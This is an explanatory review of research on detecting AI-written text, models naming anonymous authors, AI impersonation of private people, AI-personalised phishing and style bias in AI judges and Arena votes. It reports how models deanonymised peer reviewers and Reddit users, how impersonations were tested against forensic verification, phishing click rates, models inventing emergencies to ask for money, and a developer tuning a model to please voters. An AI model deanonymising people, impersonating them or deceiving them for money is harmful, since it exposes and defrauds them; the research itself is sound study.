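False positives were very rare. Among 9,687 English texts reliably known to be human-written, Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one as AI-written (0.01%) and Pangram flagged none. These counts are too small to rank the two, since a detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.03% would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of that many texts. The rate may be higher on new writing. Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human, though nobody knows for certain who wrote them.

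The scores in the last row are lower partly because the collections count a human text as AI prose once a model has edited it, however lightly. The lightest edits in one collection changed a median of only 2% of the words. A model that labels such a text human is scored as wrong, but most readers would agree with the label. Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing, so Desai and colleagues did not score it on these documents. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the smaller sample, identified 81% of the AI prose in this category and 96.5% in the fully AI texts.

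Models improved quickly. On the sample, with the four categories weighted equally, GPT-4o correctly identified the source of both the prose and the ideas 27% of the time, GPT-5.2 59% and Fable 5.2 91%. The correlation between accuracy and a model's general ability was 0.94. Memory of the public collections doesn't seem to explain the results, because accuracy on 200 stories from after the models' training ended was at most 3.4 points lower than on the older fiction.

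One of the paper's authors works for Pangram Labs, which also provided its detector for free, but the comparison does not favor the company. Desai and colleagues calculate that GPT-6.1 Sol costs $27 per thousand documents and Pangram costs $376. They also cite a September 2026 evaluation by Vals AI, a company that tests models, in which Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were competitive with commercial detectors.

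Unlike most detectors, these models can explain their verdicts, but the explanations aren't always a reliable guide to what determined the verdicts. For 9.5% of the fully human texts, Opus 5.5 cited a date in the text as evidence that it was older than language models. Yet when the researchers changed every year to 2026 in 190 dated documents, at most four of its verdicts on prose changed, no more than when they reran the same prompt.

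### How many of these texts involved a style request

Only one of the 24 collections in this test, Epoch AI's, is labelled as built around imitation. It supplied 297 of the 16,149 fully AI texts, or 1.8%. A detector that missed all 297 could still score 98% overall. One that missed 10% of them, as the earlier version of Pangram did with imitations, would lose less than 0.2 points.

The 97% scores of Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 are therefore good evidence that they recognise ordinary AI text, but almost no evidence of how well they recognise imitations. The newer detectors are better in general than the ones Epoch AI tested, so they may well handle imitations better too. But small average losses can hide large ones. *Who Can You Hide Behind?* (Ameen, Rafat and Islam, 2026) reports that one commercial detector's median score fell from 100% to 0% after author-style rewriting. The study had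 no plain rewrite for comparison, so it can't show how much of the fall was due to style.

Researchers could settle the question for frontier models by repeating Epoch AI's paired design, with and without the samples, using those models as the judges.

### Recognising which company's model wrote a text

Desai and colleagues also asked five models to name the developer of an AI text, without giving them a list of candidates. The texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies, with 25 of each kind per model. The prompts used to generate them specified a subject, and for the news articles a length, but no author to imitate. The test therefore measures how recognisable each company's default style is.

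| Judge | Right company: Anthropic, Google or OpenAI | Right company: the other eight | Exact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The three best judges gave similar descriptions of each large company's style. They associated GPT models with hedged claims and aphorisms, Claude with dry wit and quiet endings, and Gemini with stacked adjectives, clichés and invented quotations. So the main sources still differ enough to tell apart, although many researchers have found that AI writing is becoming more uniform.

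The first column, for example, shows the share of Claude texts that the judges recognised as Claude's, not the share of "Claude" verdicts that were correct. The best three judges also answered "Claude" for at least 89% of texts by two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. In a set with equal numbers of Claude and Kimi K3 texts, nearly half of their "Claude" verdicts would therefore be wrong.

The likely reason is *distillation*, training one model on another's output. Anthropic has accused the makers of both models of doing this with Claude. The judges also found some of Claude's specific habits in these two models' texts, much more often than in texts from the same companies' earlier models. Fable 5.2 had named the correct maker for 93% of the texts from Kimi K2.5, two releases earlier. If distillation is the cause, a default style can pass from one company's model to another's through fine-tuning.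 For some other misidentified models, the judges cited few of Claude's traits and may have just guessed a familiar name.

### Naming a human author

In the third part of the study, the models had to name the person who wrote a text. This is much harder than ordinary authorship attribution because the models again had no list of candidates. To rule out memorised answers, the researchers used texts that had never been public with their writers' names or that came from after Opus 5.5's release.

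The largest set consisted of 15,136 anonymous peer reviews for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of them, Opus 5.5 for 49% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5%. Fable also identified the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. It was right more often for users who had written more, with 69% accuracy for those with more than 500 posts or comments in a forum over the previous year and 2% for those with none.

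The models could often predict which writers they would recognise. The researchers gave them only a name and asked them to rate its familiarity from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0, and 76% of those by people it rated 3. A model can't match even a distinctive style to a person if it has no memory of that person's other writing.

Models can identify a writer from content as well as style. Reviewers often cite their own papers, and Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 80% of public reviews with such a citation but only 17% of the rest. In a test with 34 recent papers on language technology, Opus 5.5 saw five keywords from each paper and had to suggest two researchers who work on the problem. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. With the title and abstract, this rose to 53%. Given the full text and asked who wrote it, Opus was right 76% of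 the time. The full text adds content as well as style, so the last gain isn't purely due to style.

### Why rewriting only partly hides an author

Someone who wants to stay anonymous might ask a model to disguise their writing style. Desai and colleagues tested this by having Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text twice to make the author's style harder to identify, while keeping the content and meaning. Opus 5.5 and Argon then tried to name the author.

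| Texts | Judge | Named before rewriting | Named after | Share of successes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews | Both | 41% | 15–16% | just over a third |
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% | 62% |
| Reddit comments | Argon | 10.0% | 6.9% | 69% |
| Public peer reviews | Both | 21–24% | 15% | about two thirds |
| Stories | Argon | 18.6% | 15.8% | 85% |
| Research papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 31.4% | 90% |

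Rewriting a text changes its wording but is supposed to preserve its content, which can be enough to identify the author. Suppose a reviewer objects that a paper ignores a little-known method for correcting biased samples, and cites two obscure studies that used it. A model can reword every sentence of the review and still keep the objection and both citations. If only three or four people would make that objection, a judge with information about their work has a good chance of identifying the reviewer.

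The results for research papers fit this explanation. The models could often name an author from the title and abstract alone, and rewriting these made little difference. The results for reviews that Pangram judged to be fully AI-written also fit. The models named the person who submitted the review only 1 to 4% of the time, perhaps because AI had supplied the opinions as well as the wording. However, the people who submitted these reviews may also have been less well known, so the comparison with rewritten reviews is rough.

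Recognition also depends on how familiar the model is with the author. For 34 stories, Opus 5.5 rated the author as very familiar. It recognised 32 of these stories in their original form and an average of 27.5 after rewriting. Either the plots and themes were enough to recognise them, or the rewrites kept some of the authors' style.

Rewriting cut correct identifications by nearly two thirds for the private peer reviews, which suggests that wording had been an important clue to who wrote them. But these figures probably overstate how well rewriting protects writers, because the strongest judge, Fable 5.2, was not included in this test. On the original Reddit comments, it was right nearly twice as often as Opus 5.5.

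A student or reviewer who has a model rewrite their text to hide their identity might also be accused of using AI to do the work. The best frontier models recognised AI prose in more than 80% of documents where a person had supplied the ideas.

### Imitating a person from a username

A model that remembers a person's writing well enough to recognise it might also be able to imitate it without samples. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit users, giving it only the username and the forum. They then asked Opus 5.5 who had written each comment. The table shows how often it named the intended user for at least one of the two comments.

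| Opus 5.5's knowledge of the user | Users | Imitations recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, and identified from real comments | 166 | 45% |
| Identified from real comments, but not familiar | 31 | 16% |
| Familiar, but not identified from real comments | 219 | 4% |
| Neither | 149 | 0% |

Earlier experiments suggested that models need writing samples to imitate people who aren't famous, and imitate them poorly even then. That may still be true for most of these users, since the imitations succeeded for only 88 of the 565. But a heavy user of a programming forum who has published nothing under their own name can be almost as familiar to a recent model as a minor novelist.

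The test favours the imitations because the same model wrote and judged them. If Opus 5.5 associates a user with complaints about a certain programming language, it could put such a complaint in the comment and later attribute the comment to that user because of it, even if the sentences sound nothing like the user's own. Regular readers of the forum would be better judges.

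## Impersonating a private person in emails and messages

Criminals impersonated people in writing long before language models existed. In several murder cases, the killer sent text messages from the victim's phone to make the family think the victim was still alive. Jamie Starbuck killed his wife Debbie during a trip around the world and sent emails in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too, but the forensic linguists on the case saw that he used them for a different grammatical purpose than she did.

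Baoyi Zeng and Andrea Nini recount these cases in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026). They tested whether a language model could imitate an ordinary person well enough to fool the methods that forensic linguists use. The linguist compares a disputed text with texts the person is known to have written, and judges how strongly the evidence suggests that the same person wrote it.

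### Likelihood ratios

Forensic scientists often express the strength of evidence as a *likelihood ratio*:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | this person wrote the text) / P(evidence | someone else wrote it)

Here the evidence is the score that a verification method gives the disputed text. Suppose someone sends a threatening email from an office account that ten people can use, including Anna. If nothing else points to anyone, the odds that Anna wrote it are 1 to 9. A verification method compares the email with Anna's known emails and gives it a score of 0.7. In earlier tests, 40% of same-author pairs got about this score, but only 2% of different-author pairs did. The likelihood ratio is 40 divided by 2, or 20, and it multiplies the prior odds:

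posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = 1/9 × 20 = 20/9

The odds that Anna wrote the email are now 20 to 9, a probability of about 69%. If 1,000 people could have used the account, the same ratio would give odds of 20 to 999, or about 2%. The linguist therefore reports only the ratio and leaves the prior odds to the court, which knows the rest of the evidence.

Researchers usually take the logarithm of the ratio. In base 10, a ratio of 20 becomes 1.3 and 1/20 becomes −1.3. A positive number supports the named person, a negative number supports a different author, and zero supports neither.

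The 2% in the example comes from pairs of human writers, so it doesn't apply if the alternative is that a model imitated Anna. The relevant figure is then how often imitations get this score. If 10% of them do, the ratio falls from 20 to 4, and the probability that Anna wrote the email falls from 69% to 31%. A linguist who didn't consider AI imitation would therefore overstate the case against her.

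### How the test worked

Zeng and Nini had GPT-4o imitate people from three collections of human writing: emails by 76 Enron employees, text and chat messages by 46 people, and tweets by 60 people in the UK. From each collection they took one text by someone GPT-4o was not imitating. GPT-4o received samples of each target's writing and rewrote that text as if the target had written it, so all the imitations in a collection had the same content. The researchers tried four levels of prompting effort, from a one-sentence request to a procedure in which the model planned, wrote several versions and chose between them.

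The researchers ran six verification methods on the results. Three of these use features that a person can inspect, and for these the researchers first replaced most content words with grammatical labels so that a shared topic couldn't make two texts look alike. "The contractors built a strange house" becomes something like "the NOUN VERB a ADJECTIVE NOUN". One method then searches the disputed text for nine-character sequences that also occur in the target's known writing. Another checks whether the disputed text is closer to the target's writing than to texts by many other people. The third, LambdaG, models how the target strings together function words such as "of", "which" and "because", and calculates whether the disputed text is more probable under that model than under models of other people's grammar.

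The other three methods, LUAR and two similar neural networks called STAR and AdHominem, compare style embeddings. Training moves the embeddings of texts by the same person closer together and the embeddings of texts by different people further apart. The input to all three methods was the full text, including content words.

### What the methods concluded

The great majority of the log-likelihood ratios were negative, so the methods generally favoured a different author. The evidence against the target was strongest for imitated tweets and weakest for imitated emails. STAR gave strong evidence against the target in every condition, while AdHominem's ratios were close to zero, which is little evidence either way. None of the four levels of prompting was consistently better than the others, and the elaborate procedures did not reliably work better than the one-sentence request.

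LambdaG and the method that uses a crowd of other writers correctly rejected a slightly smaller share of the imitations than of real texts by other people, so GPT-4o's imitations occasionally passed as the real person's writing. LUAR and STAR rejected a larger share of the imitations than of the real texts in all three collections. The largest difference was on emails, where LUAR's rejection rate was 69% higher for imitations than for real emails by other employees. The method based on character sequences had a 40% higher rejection rate for imitations.

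These figures are relative, and they also show how weak the methods were on human emails. A rejection rate can't exceed 100%, so if LUAR's rate rose by 69%, its rate on human emails was at most 59% (100 divided by 1.69), and it wrongly accepted at least 41% of the emails by other employees. By the same calculation, the character-sequence method's rate was at most 71%. On emails, LUAR was much better at recognizing that Anna wasn't the author when GPT-4o had written the text than when a colleague had.

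### Varied vocabulary and predictable words

Zeng and Nini think some methods did better on the imitations because GPT-4o's vocabulary was too varied. They measured variety by the number of different words as a share of all the words in a text, by how evenly the text uses its words (entropy), and by how far a file-compression program can shrink it, since repetitive text shrinks more. The imitations were more varied than the targets' own writing on all three measures in all three collections.

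This explanation fits the character-sequence method best. A person who often writes "let me know" also often produces the sequence "let me kn". An imitation that words the same thought differently each time contains fewer of the person's usual sequences. The explanation is more speculative for LUAR and STAR, whose numbers are hard to interpret. Zeng and Nini suggest that these two methods may be partly detecting AI text in general.

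The result may seem to contradict the finding that AI essays have low perplexity, but the two measures count different things. Vocabulary variety compares the words of a text with one another, while perplexity compares them with a language model's predictions. Here are two invented messages of 11 words each:

- "Got it, got it. Ship it Friday, ship it to Leeds."
- "Thanks for the update. Please send everything to Leeds on Friday."

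The first message has only six different words, because "it" appears four times and "got" and "ship" twice each. The second never repeats a word, so it is as varied as possible. But it is probably also more predictable, because a language model would assign a high probability to "Thanks for the update" at the start of a work email, and not to "Got it, got it".

Newer models also repeat a person's phrases less than the person does. The Amazon reviewers in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* repeated 58 sentences word for word between two sets of their own reviews. Claude Opus 4.5 reused 11 to 17 of their sentences, depending on the prompt, and GPT-5.2 reused two or three. The human comparison covered about 1.5 times as many reviews, but that isn't enough to explain the difference.

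Some of the variety in Zeng and Nini's imitations could come from the source texts. If the one email that GPT-4o rewrote happened to cover many subjects, every imitation of it would have a wide vocabulary, whoever the target was. The same pattern appeared in three collections, which makes a coincidence less likely. Measuring the source texts the same way would show how much of the variety GPT-4o added.

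### Why an earlier test on Enron emails came out differently

Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o imitate Enron employees, and their verification program accepted 96% of the imitations. The model and the source of the emails were the same, so the difference must come from the rest of the design.

The most important difference is probably topic, which could raise the scores in Wang and colleagues' test but not in Zeng and Nini's. Zeng and Nini's imitations took their content from another person's email, and three of their six methods ignored most content words anyway. Zeng and Nini themselves point to another difference, which is that Wang and colleagues used a program they had built for their own study, while Zeng and Nini used established methods.

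The writing task also differed. Wang and colleagues' models wrote from a summary, while Zeng and Nini's model rewrote a complete text, so some of the original writer's phrasing may have survived. A real impersonator would probably choose a subject the target often writes about rather than start from a stranger's email, so Zeng and Nini's test may be somewhat harder for the model than a real case. Testing both sets of imitations with both sets of methods would show how much each difference matters.

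The result also covers only prompting, with one model from 2024. Most newer models were no better at imitating the Amazon reviewers, but fine-tuning might improve the imitations, as it did with novelists. Zeng and Nini describe their imagined attacker as "entry-level" and accept that a more determined one could do better. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* cites work by Alperin and colleagues in which more strategic attacks got imitations past verification programs up to 78% of the time. Another weakness is the single source text per collection, because a different text might have been easier or harder to disguise.

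### Whether people who know the target are deceived

A fraudster has to deceive the recipient, who is unlikely to check an email with LambdaG before answering it. Recipients may miss differences that a program would detect, but they also know things about the supposed sender that were not available to any program in these tests.

In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) had 114 people hold three-minute chats with either a person they knew or an AI imitating that person. Participants knew their partner might be an AI. They had to say which it was and rate how human it seemed, from 1 to 7. The researchers built imitations of 12 people. Some were models prompted with a sample chat, and others were copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, fine-tuned on the person's messages. Most versions could also look up facts in a summary of the person's message history. Some conversations were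 about general subjects, such as pineapple on pizza, and others were about personal ones, such as a favourite holiday.

| Chat partner | Could look up facts | Judged human | Rating, general subjects | Rating, personal subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | Yes | 5% | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| o1, prompted | Yes | 13% | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | Yes | 25% | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | No | 42% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
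| Llama, fine-tuned | Yes | 44% | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| The real person | – | 71% | 4.4 | 5.1 |

The prompted models had facts about the person but mostly failed, often because they were too polished and too enthusiastic. The fine-tuned model did much better even without those facts. Looking up facts seemed to help it with personal subjects, but its overall success rate hardly changed. In these chats, matching the person's style apparently mattered more than having many facts about them. However, the effects of style and facts can't be fully separated, because a model fine-tuned on someone's messages also learns some facts about their life.

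Participants were best at exposing the models when they asked about current events or where their partner was at that moment. A model with web access could now answer many questions about the news, but it would still have to guess or invent the person's surroundings. People who rarely texted with the target had trouble spotting the AI, even if they were close friends or siblings. All the models tested eventually took part in scenarios involving financial deception, such as inventing an emergency and asking for money.

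Strangers may be easier to convince than acquaintances. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) again used a small open model, this time to generate replies by several methods from ten years of one volunteer's private messages. Seven acquaintances and five strangers ranked these replies alongside the volunteer's own. The acquaintances put the real reply first most often, whereas the strangers preferred the replies of one AI version. A new employee who has never met the chief executive is in much the same position as those strangers. Fine-tuning helped mainly with everyday chat, and looking up old messages helped mainly with questions about the volunteer's opinions. With one target and 12 judges, the study is only suggestive.

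In *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), each judge chatted with two partners who both claimed to be the same friend and had to pick the real one. In some rounds, one partner was Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted with a personality profile, a short autobiography and relevant excerpts from ten years of the friend's messages. The judges didn't know that an AI was involved, much as most fraud victims don't expect an impersonator.

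When the AI competed with a friend who was imitating the target, judges picked the AI in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed with the target himself, they picked the AI in 7 of 20. With so few rounds, neither result can be distinguished from guessing. Asked afterwards, 6 of the 20 judges said they had suspected an AI. In a separate set of 30 rounds with no AI, judges picked the right person only 17 times, and those who were wrong were still 72% confident on average. This suggests that even friends have trouble identifying each other over text chat.

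The AI revealed itself by overdoing the target's habits. It opened with "Yo bruh" three times and used too many emojis. It also wrote "let's gooooo" early in a chat, although the target tends to save the phrase for the end. Much like Starbuck with the semicolons, the AI copied a conspicuous habit without copying how the person used it. It also failed to respond when the conversation turned to New Orleans, where the target and one of the judges had traveled together.

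### What makes people click on a fraudulent email

*Phishing* messages try to get people to open a harmful link or reveal information such as passwords. A phishing email often has to fool the recipient only once, without a conversation. The largest experiment here shows that facts about the recipient matter more than fluent writing.

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent simulated phishing emails to about 7,700 people as part of a university's security training. About 3.9% clicked on the link in a generic email, whether a person or a model had written it. The click rate rose to 10.0% when a model tailored the email to public information about the recipient, and to 24.2% when a person did. The model's higher click rate therefore came from the tailoring, which could change the supposed sender and the story as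 well as the details. The emails did not copy any particular person's style.

The gap between 10.0 and 24.2% suggests that the open models in this experiment were worse than people at choosing or using the information. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) found no such gap. In that experiment, 54% of people who received AI-personalised emails clicked on a link, as did 54% of those who received emails by human experts and 12% of those who received ordinary phishing emails. But it had only 101 participants in four groups, so its estimates are much less precise.

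Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, studied why details make phishing emails more persuasive. They had GPT-4o write emails to 180 American workers using four levels of detail about each person's job, and asked the workers how they would respond to each email. The share who said they would open the link rose from 32% when GPT-4o had only the workplace to 43% when it also had the person's name, job and duties, a colleague's first name and a shared project. The workers knew the emails were simulated phishing, so these percentages don't predict how many would click in real life.

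Mentioning the colleague may explain much of the increase. When GPT-4o was given the most information, it mentioned the colleague in 300 of 358 emails. Workers said they would open the link in 47% of these, compared with about 21% of the other 58, a figure calculated from the published totals. However, the mentions were not assigned but left to GPT-4o, so the emails with a mention may have differed from the rest in other ways too.

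In their written explanations, the workers mentioned style and personal relevance equally often, each in 46% of answers. About two thirds of the comments on relevance were positive, compared with just under half of those on style. Workers judged style by whether it suited their workplace. One found a casual tone convincing because it was "typical of our office", while another thought an email was "way too white collar". Wrong facts also made emails unconvincing, as when one asked for lesson plans from someone who doesn't write any. Of the 62 comments about the medium, 58 were negative, often because the supposed sender would normally have phoned or used another app.

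None of these phishing experiments tested imitation of a particular person's writing. GPT-4o never wrote in the colleague's name, even when it had it. To measure the effect of style, researchers would need to send people the same request with the same facts, once in a neutral style and once in the style of a colleague they know. Until someone does this, the best guess is that facts and a plausible story matter most for the first click, and that style matters more in a longer exchange with someone who knows the supposed sender.

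Official statistics can't separate the two effects either, but they give some idea of the scale. According to PPC Land, the FBI received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses. The crime closest to these experiments is *business email compromise*, in which a criminal poses as someone such as a manager or supplier to get a payment. The FBI puts losses from it at $3 billion in 2025, and complaints that mentioned AI account for about $30 million of that, or 1%. The true share could be much higher, because many victims don't realise that the criminal used AI.

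## Style instructions and the scores given by AI judges and human voters

Developers often compare models by having people or AI judges choose between their answers, and a style request may affect that choice. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* by asking the same models for short, ordinary and long answers.

### One model, three scores

AlpacaEval consists of 805 requests of the kind people send to chatbots. For each one, an AI judge (GPT-4 Turbo) compares a model's answer with the answer of a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that the model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's *win rate*.

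Dubois and colleagues ran six models with the usual prompt, with an instruction to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information, and with an instruction to give as much detail as possible. The figures in brackets are win rates corrected for length.

| Model | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% (41.9%) | 50.0% (50.0%) | 64.3% (51.6%) |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% (23.0%) | 18.3% (23.7%) | 24.6% (23.2%) |
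| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% (21.6%) | 15.8% (30.2%) | 23.2% (33.8%) |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% (18.2%) | 15.7% (25.3%) | 24.4% (30.3%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% (15.8%) | 9.2% (19.3%) | 12.8% (22.0%) |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% (4.5%) | 2.6% (5.9%) | 2.9% (6.8%) |

Changing one sentence in the prompt moved GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 22.9% to 64.3%. This could also change the models' ranking. Claude 2.1 and GPT-4 scored about the same with the usual prompt, but Claude scored much higher when only Claude was told to be detailed.

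To correct for length, Dubois and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the judge's choice from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the request. They used it to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. This cut the range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rates from 41 points to 10. It also brought AlpacaEval's ranking of models closer to one based on human votes, raising the correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, although this gain could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Nobody had corrected the human votes for length, so the closer match suggests that the judge favoured long answers more than people did.

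GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers still scored 8 points below its standard ones after the correction. The concise answers may have left out something useful, since an instruction about length usually changes the content too. The correction may also have been too weak.

### How votes become ratings

The human votes came from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into ratings with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each language model a single strength, β:

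P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

A program finds the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. If A wins two thirds of its contests with B, its odds of winning are 2 to 1, and β_A − β_B is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. By convention, a lead of 400 rating points represents odds of 10 to 1, so odds of 2 to 1 correspond to a lead of about 120 points.

*Style control*, which LMSYS introduced in *Does style matter?* (2024), adds terms for the differences in style between the two answers:

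P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

The four z values compare the answers' length and their numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. For each feature, LMSYS divides the difference between the answers by their total, so 40 tokens against 20 gives 0.33, but 520 against 500 gives only 0.02. It then puts all four values on a common scale. The program estimates the γ values from the votes, along with the models' strengths (β). Each γ measures how strongly a feature is associated with winning. The published rating uses only β, so it estimates how a model would do against an opponent that wrote in the same style.

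Here is an invented example with length alone. A and B meet 200 times. A's answer is longer in 150 of these contests, and A wins 120 of them. B's answer is longer in the other 50, and A wins 25. Overall, A wins 145 to 55, a lead of 168 points. To keep the arithmetic simple, let z be 1 when A's answer is longer and −1 when B's is:

- A longer: β_A − β_B + γ = ln(120/30) = ln 4
- B longer: β_A − β_B − γ = ln(25/25) = 0

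Adding the two equations gives β_A − β_B = ln 2, so A's lead with length held fixed is 120 points. The other 48 points come from A writing the longer answer three times as often as B.

In Arena's real votes, length had a γ of 0.249, so an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival (on the common scale) had about 28% higher odds of winning. The γ values for formatting were much smaller, between 0.019 and 0.031.

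Summarizing each model's strength in a single rating is a simplification. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, examined 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the models' ratings implied. The effect was stronger when two models' answers were more alike in wording and formatting, probably because voters then compare them on the few things that differ. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard, but a developer who used the uncorrected ratings to compare a new version with the old one would underestimate the gap between them.

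### How the rankings moved

When LMSYS first applied style control in August 2024, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th. A version of GPT-4o stayed first.

GPT-4o mini's high ranking surprised many people because it was a small, cheap model. Interconnects' *GPT-4o mini changed ChatBotArena* reviews its matchups with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and notes GPT-4o mini's many lists and line breaks, but also that Claude refused too many requests. Refusals are usually short and plain, so style control may attribute some of Claude's losses to style when voters were objecting to the refusal itself.

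Arena's leaderboard has applied style control by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). But Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the ranking of models with web search went back to a formula without it in August 2025, because style had different effects there. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published under Arena's earlier name, LMArena, also tries controlling for emojis and how positive an answer sounds. In May 2026 Arena began correcting some of its votes for two biases unrelated to style, one of which favours the answer on the left. Its newer ranking of AI agents relies less on votes and more on what users do, such as downloading a file or trying again.

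Developers have a reason to tailor their models to the voters. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick in Arena that it had customised to appeal to them. In a statement reproduced by Simon Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Arena also changed its rules.

### Human votes in 2026

Recent voters still favour long and heavily formatted answers. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model, and visitors to a conference and a website compared the chatbots' answers. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

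The comparison included NVIDIA Instruct, NVIDIA's own chatbot built on that base model. Without style control, it scored 1,182 points, and the best of the agents' chatbots, trained by GPT-6 Astra, scored 1,161. With style control, they scored 1,094 and 1,095 respectively. The agents then received the votes on their chatbots and had three days to improve them. The median answer from Astra's chatbot fell from 519 tokens to 305, and its deficit to NVIDIA Instruct without style control grew from 21 points to 93. With style control, the two chatbots were still level.

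The agent run by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash instead made its chatbot's answers longer. The median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and the chatbot's deficit against NVIDIA Instruct shrank from 207 points to 35. Both deficits are style-controlled, so extra words alone could not have produced the gain if the correction had fully captured the effect of length. Many of the earlier answers were probably incomplete, and the agent had changed the chatbot's training as well as its instructions.

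In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed a much larger set of votes, about 137,000 French votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had about 20% higher odds of winning when they controlled only for formatting and for which models wrote the answers. The figure fell to 11% when they also controlled for length and language. Varied vocabulary had a stronger association, at 17%, but Arena's formula has no term for it.

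The full set of controls moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. In July 2026, switching on the simpler control for length and formatting on Compar:IA's public leaderboard moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

Bold text mattered less to people who had continued the conversation before voting. With the full controls, its association with winning was 15.8% after one question and 3.1% after several. People who ask several questions may judge models more by what they have learned about them, but they may also differ from other voters or ask different kinds of questions.

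### AI judges and rewritten answers

Votes on a public website can't isolate the effect of style, because two models rarely give answers with the same content. Experiments with AI judges can come closer, since a researcher can rewrite an answer in a different style and have the judge score it again.

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, did this with answers from a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B. They had GPT-4o mini rewrite the answers in three styles and told it to keep all the factual claims. In a fourth version, they changed one important fact in each answer. GPT-4o mini also judged the answers.

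| Change to the answers | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Obnoxious, sarcastic tone | 96% |

Comparing 13% with 96% is not quite fair, because one version changed a single fact and the other changed the whole answer. A person who asked an ordinary question would also have good reason to mark down an obnoxious reply. The penalty for compression is more worrying because many users want short answers, though the compressed versions may have lost explanations that the judge valued.

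Feuer and colleagues also had four judges rate each answer's style, correctness, completeness, safety and conciseness before giving an overall preference. Across models, style ratings had an average correlation of 0.999 with overall scores, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. These correlations don't prove that style determined the overall scores, because a judge that favors an answer overall may rate it highly on every criterion.

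In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) used a cleaner design with five judges. Some pairs of answers had the same content, one in plain prose and the other with markdown, the symbols that produce headings, bullet points and bold text. Other pairs contained an answer and a version about 2.8 times as long with no new facts. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The scores below are the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the markdown or longer version, minus the share in which it preferred the other one.

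| Judge | Markdown | Added length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown, but they disagreed about length. All five could recognise missing content, preferring a complete answer to one cut to about 40% of its length in at least 88% of cases. Having the judges reason step by step before their verdict reduced the preference for markdown without removing it, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude.

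### Whether the bias has shrunk

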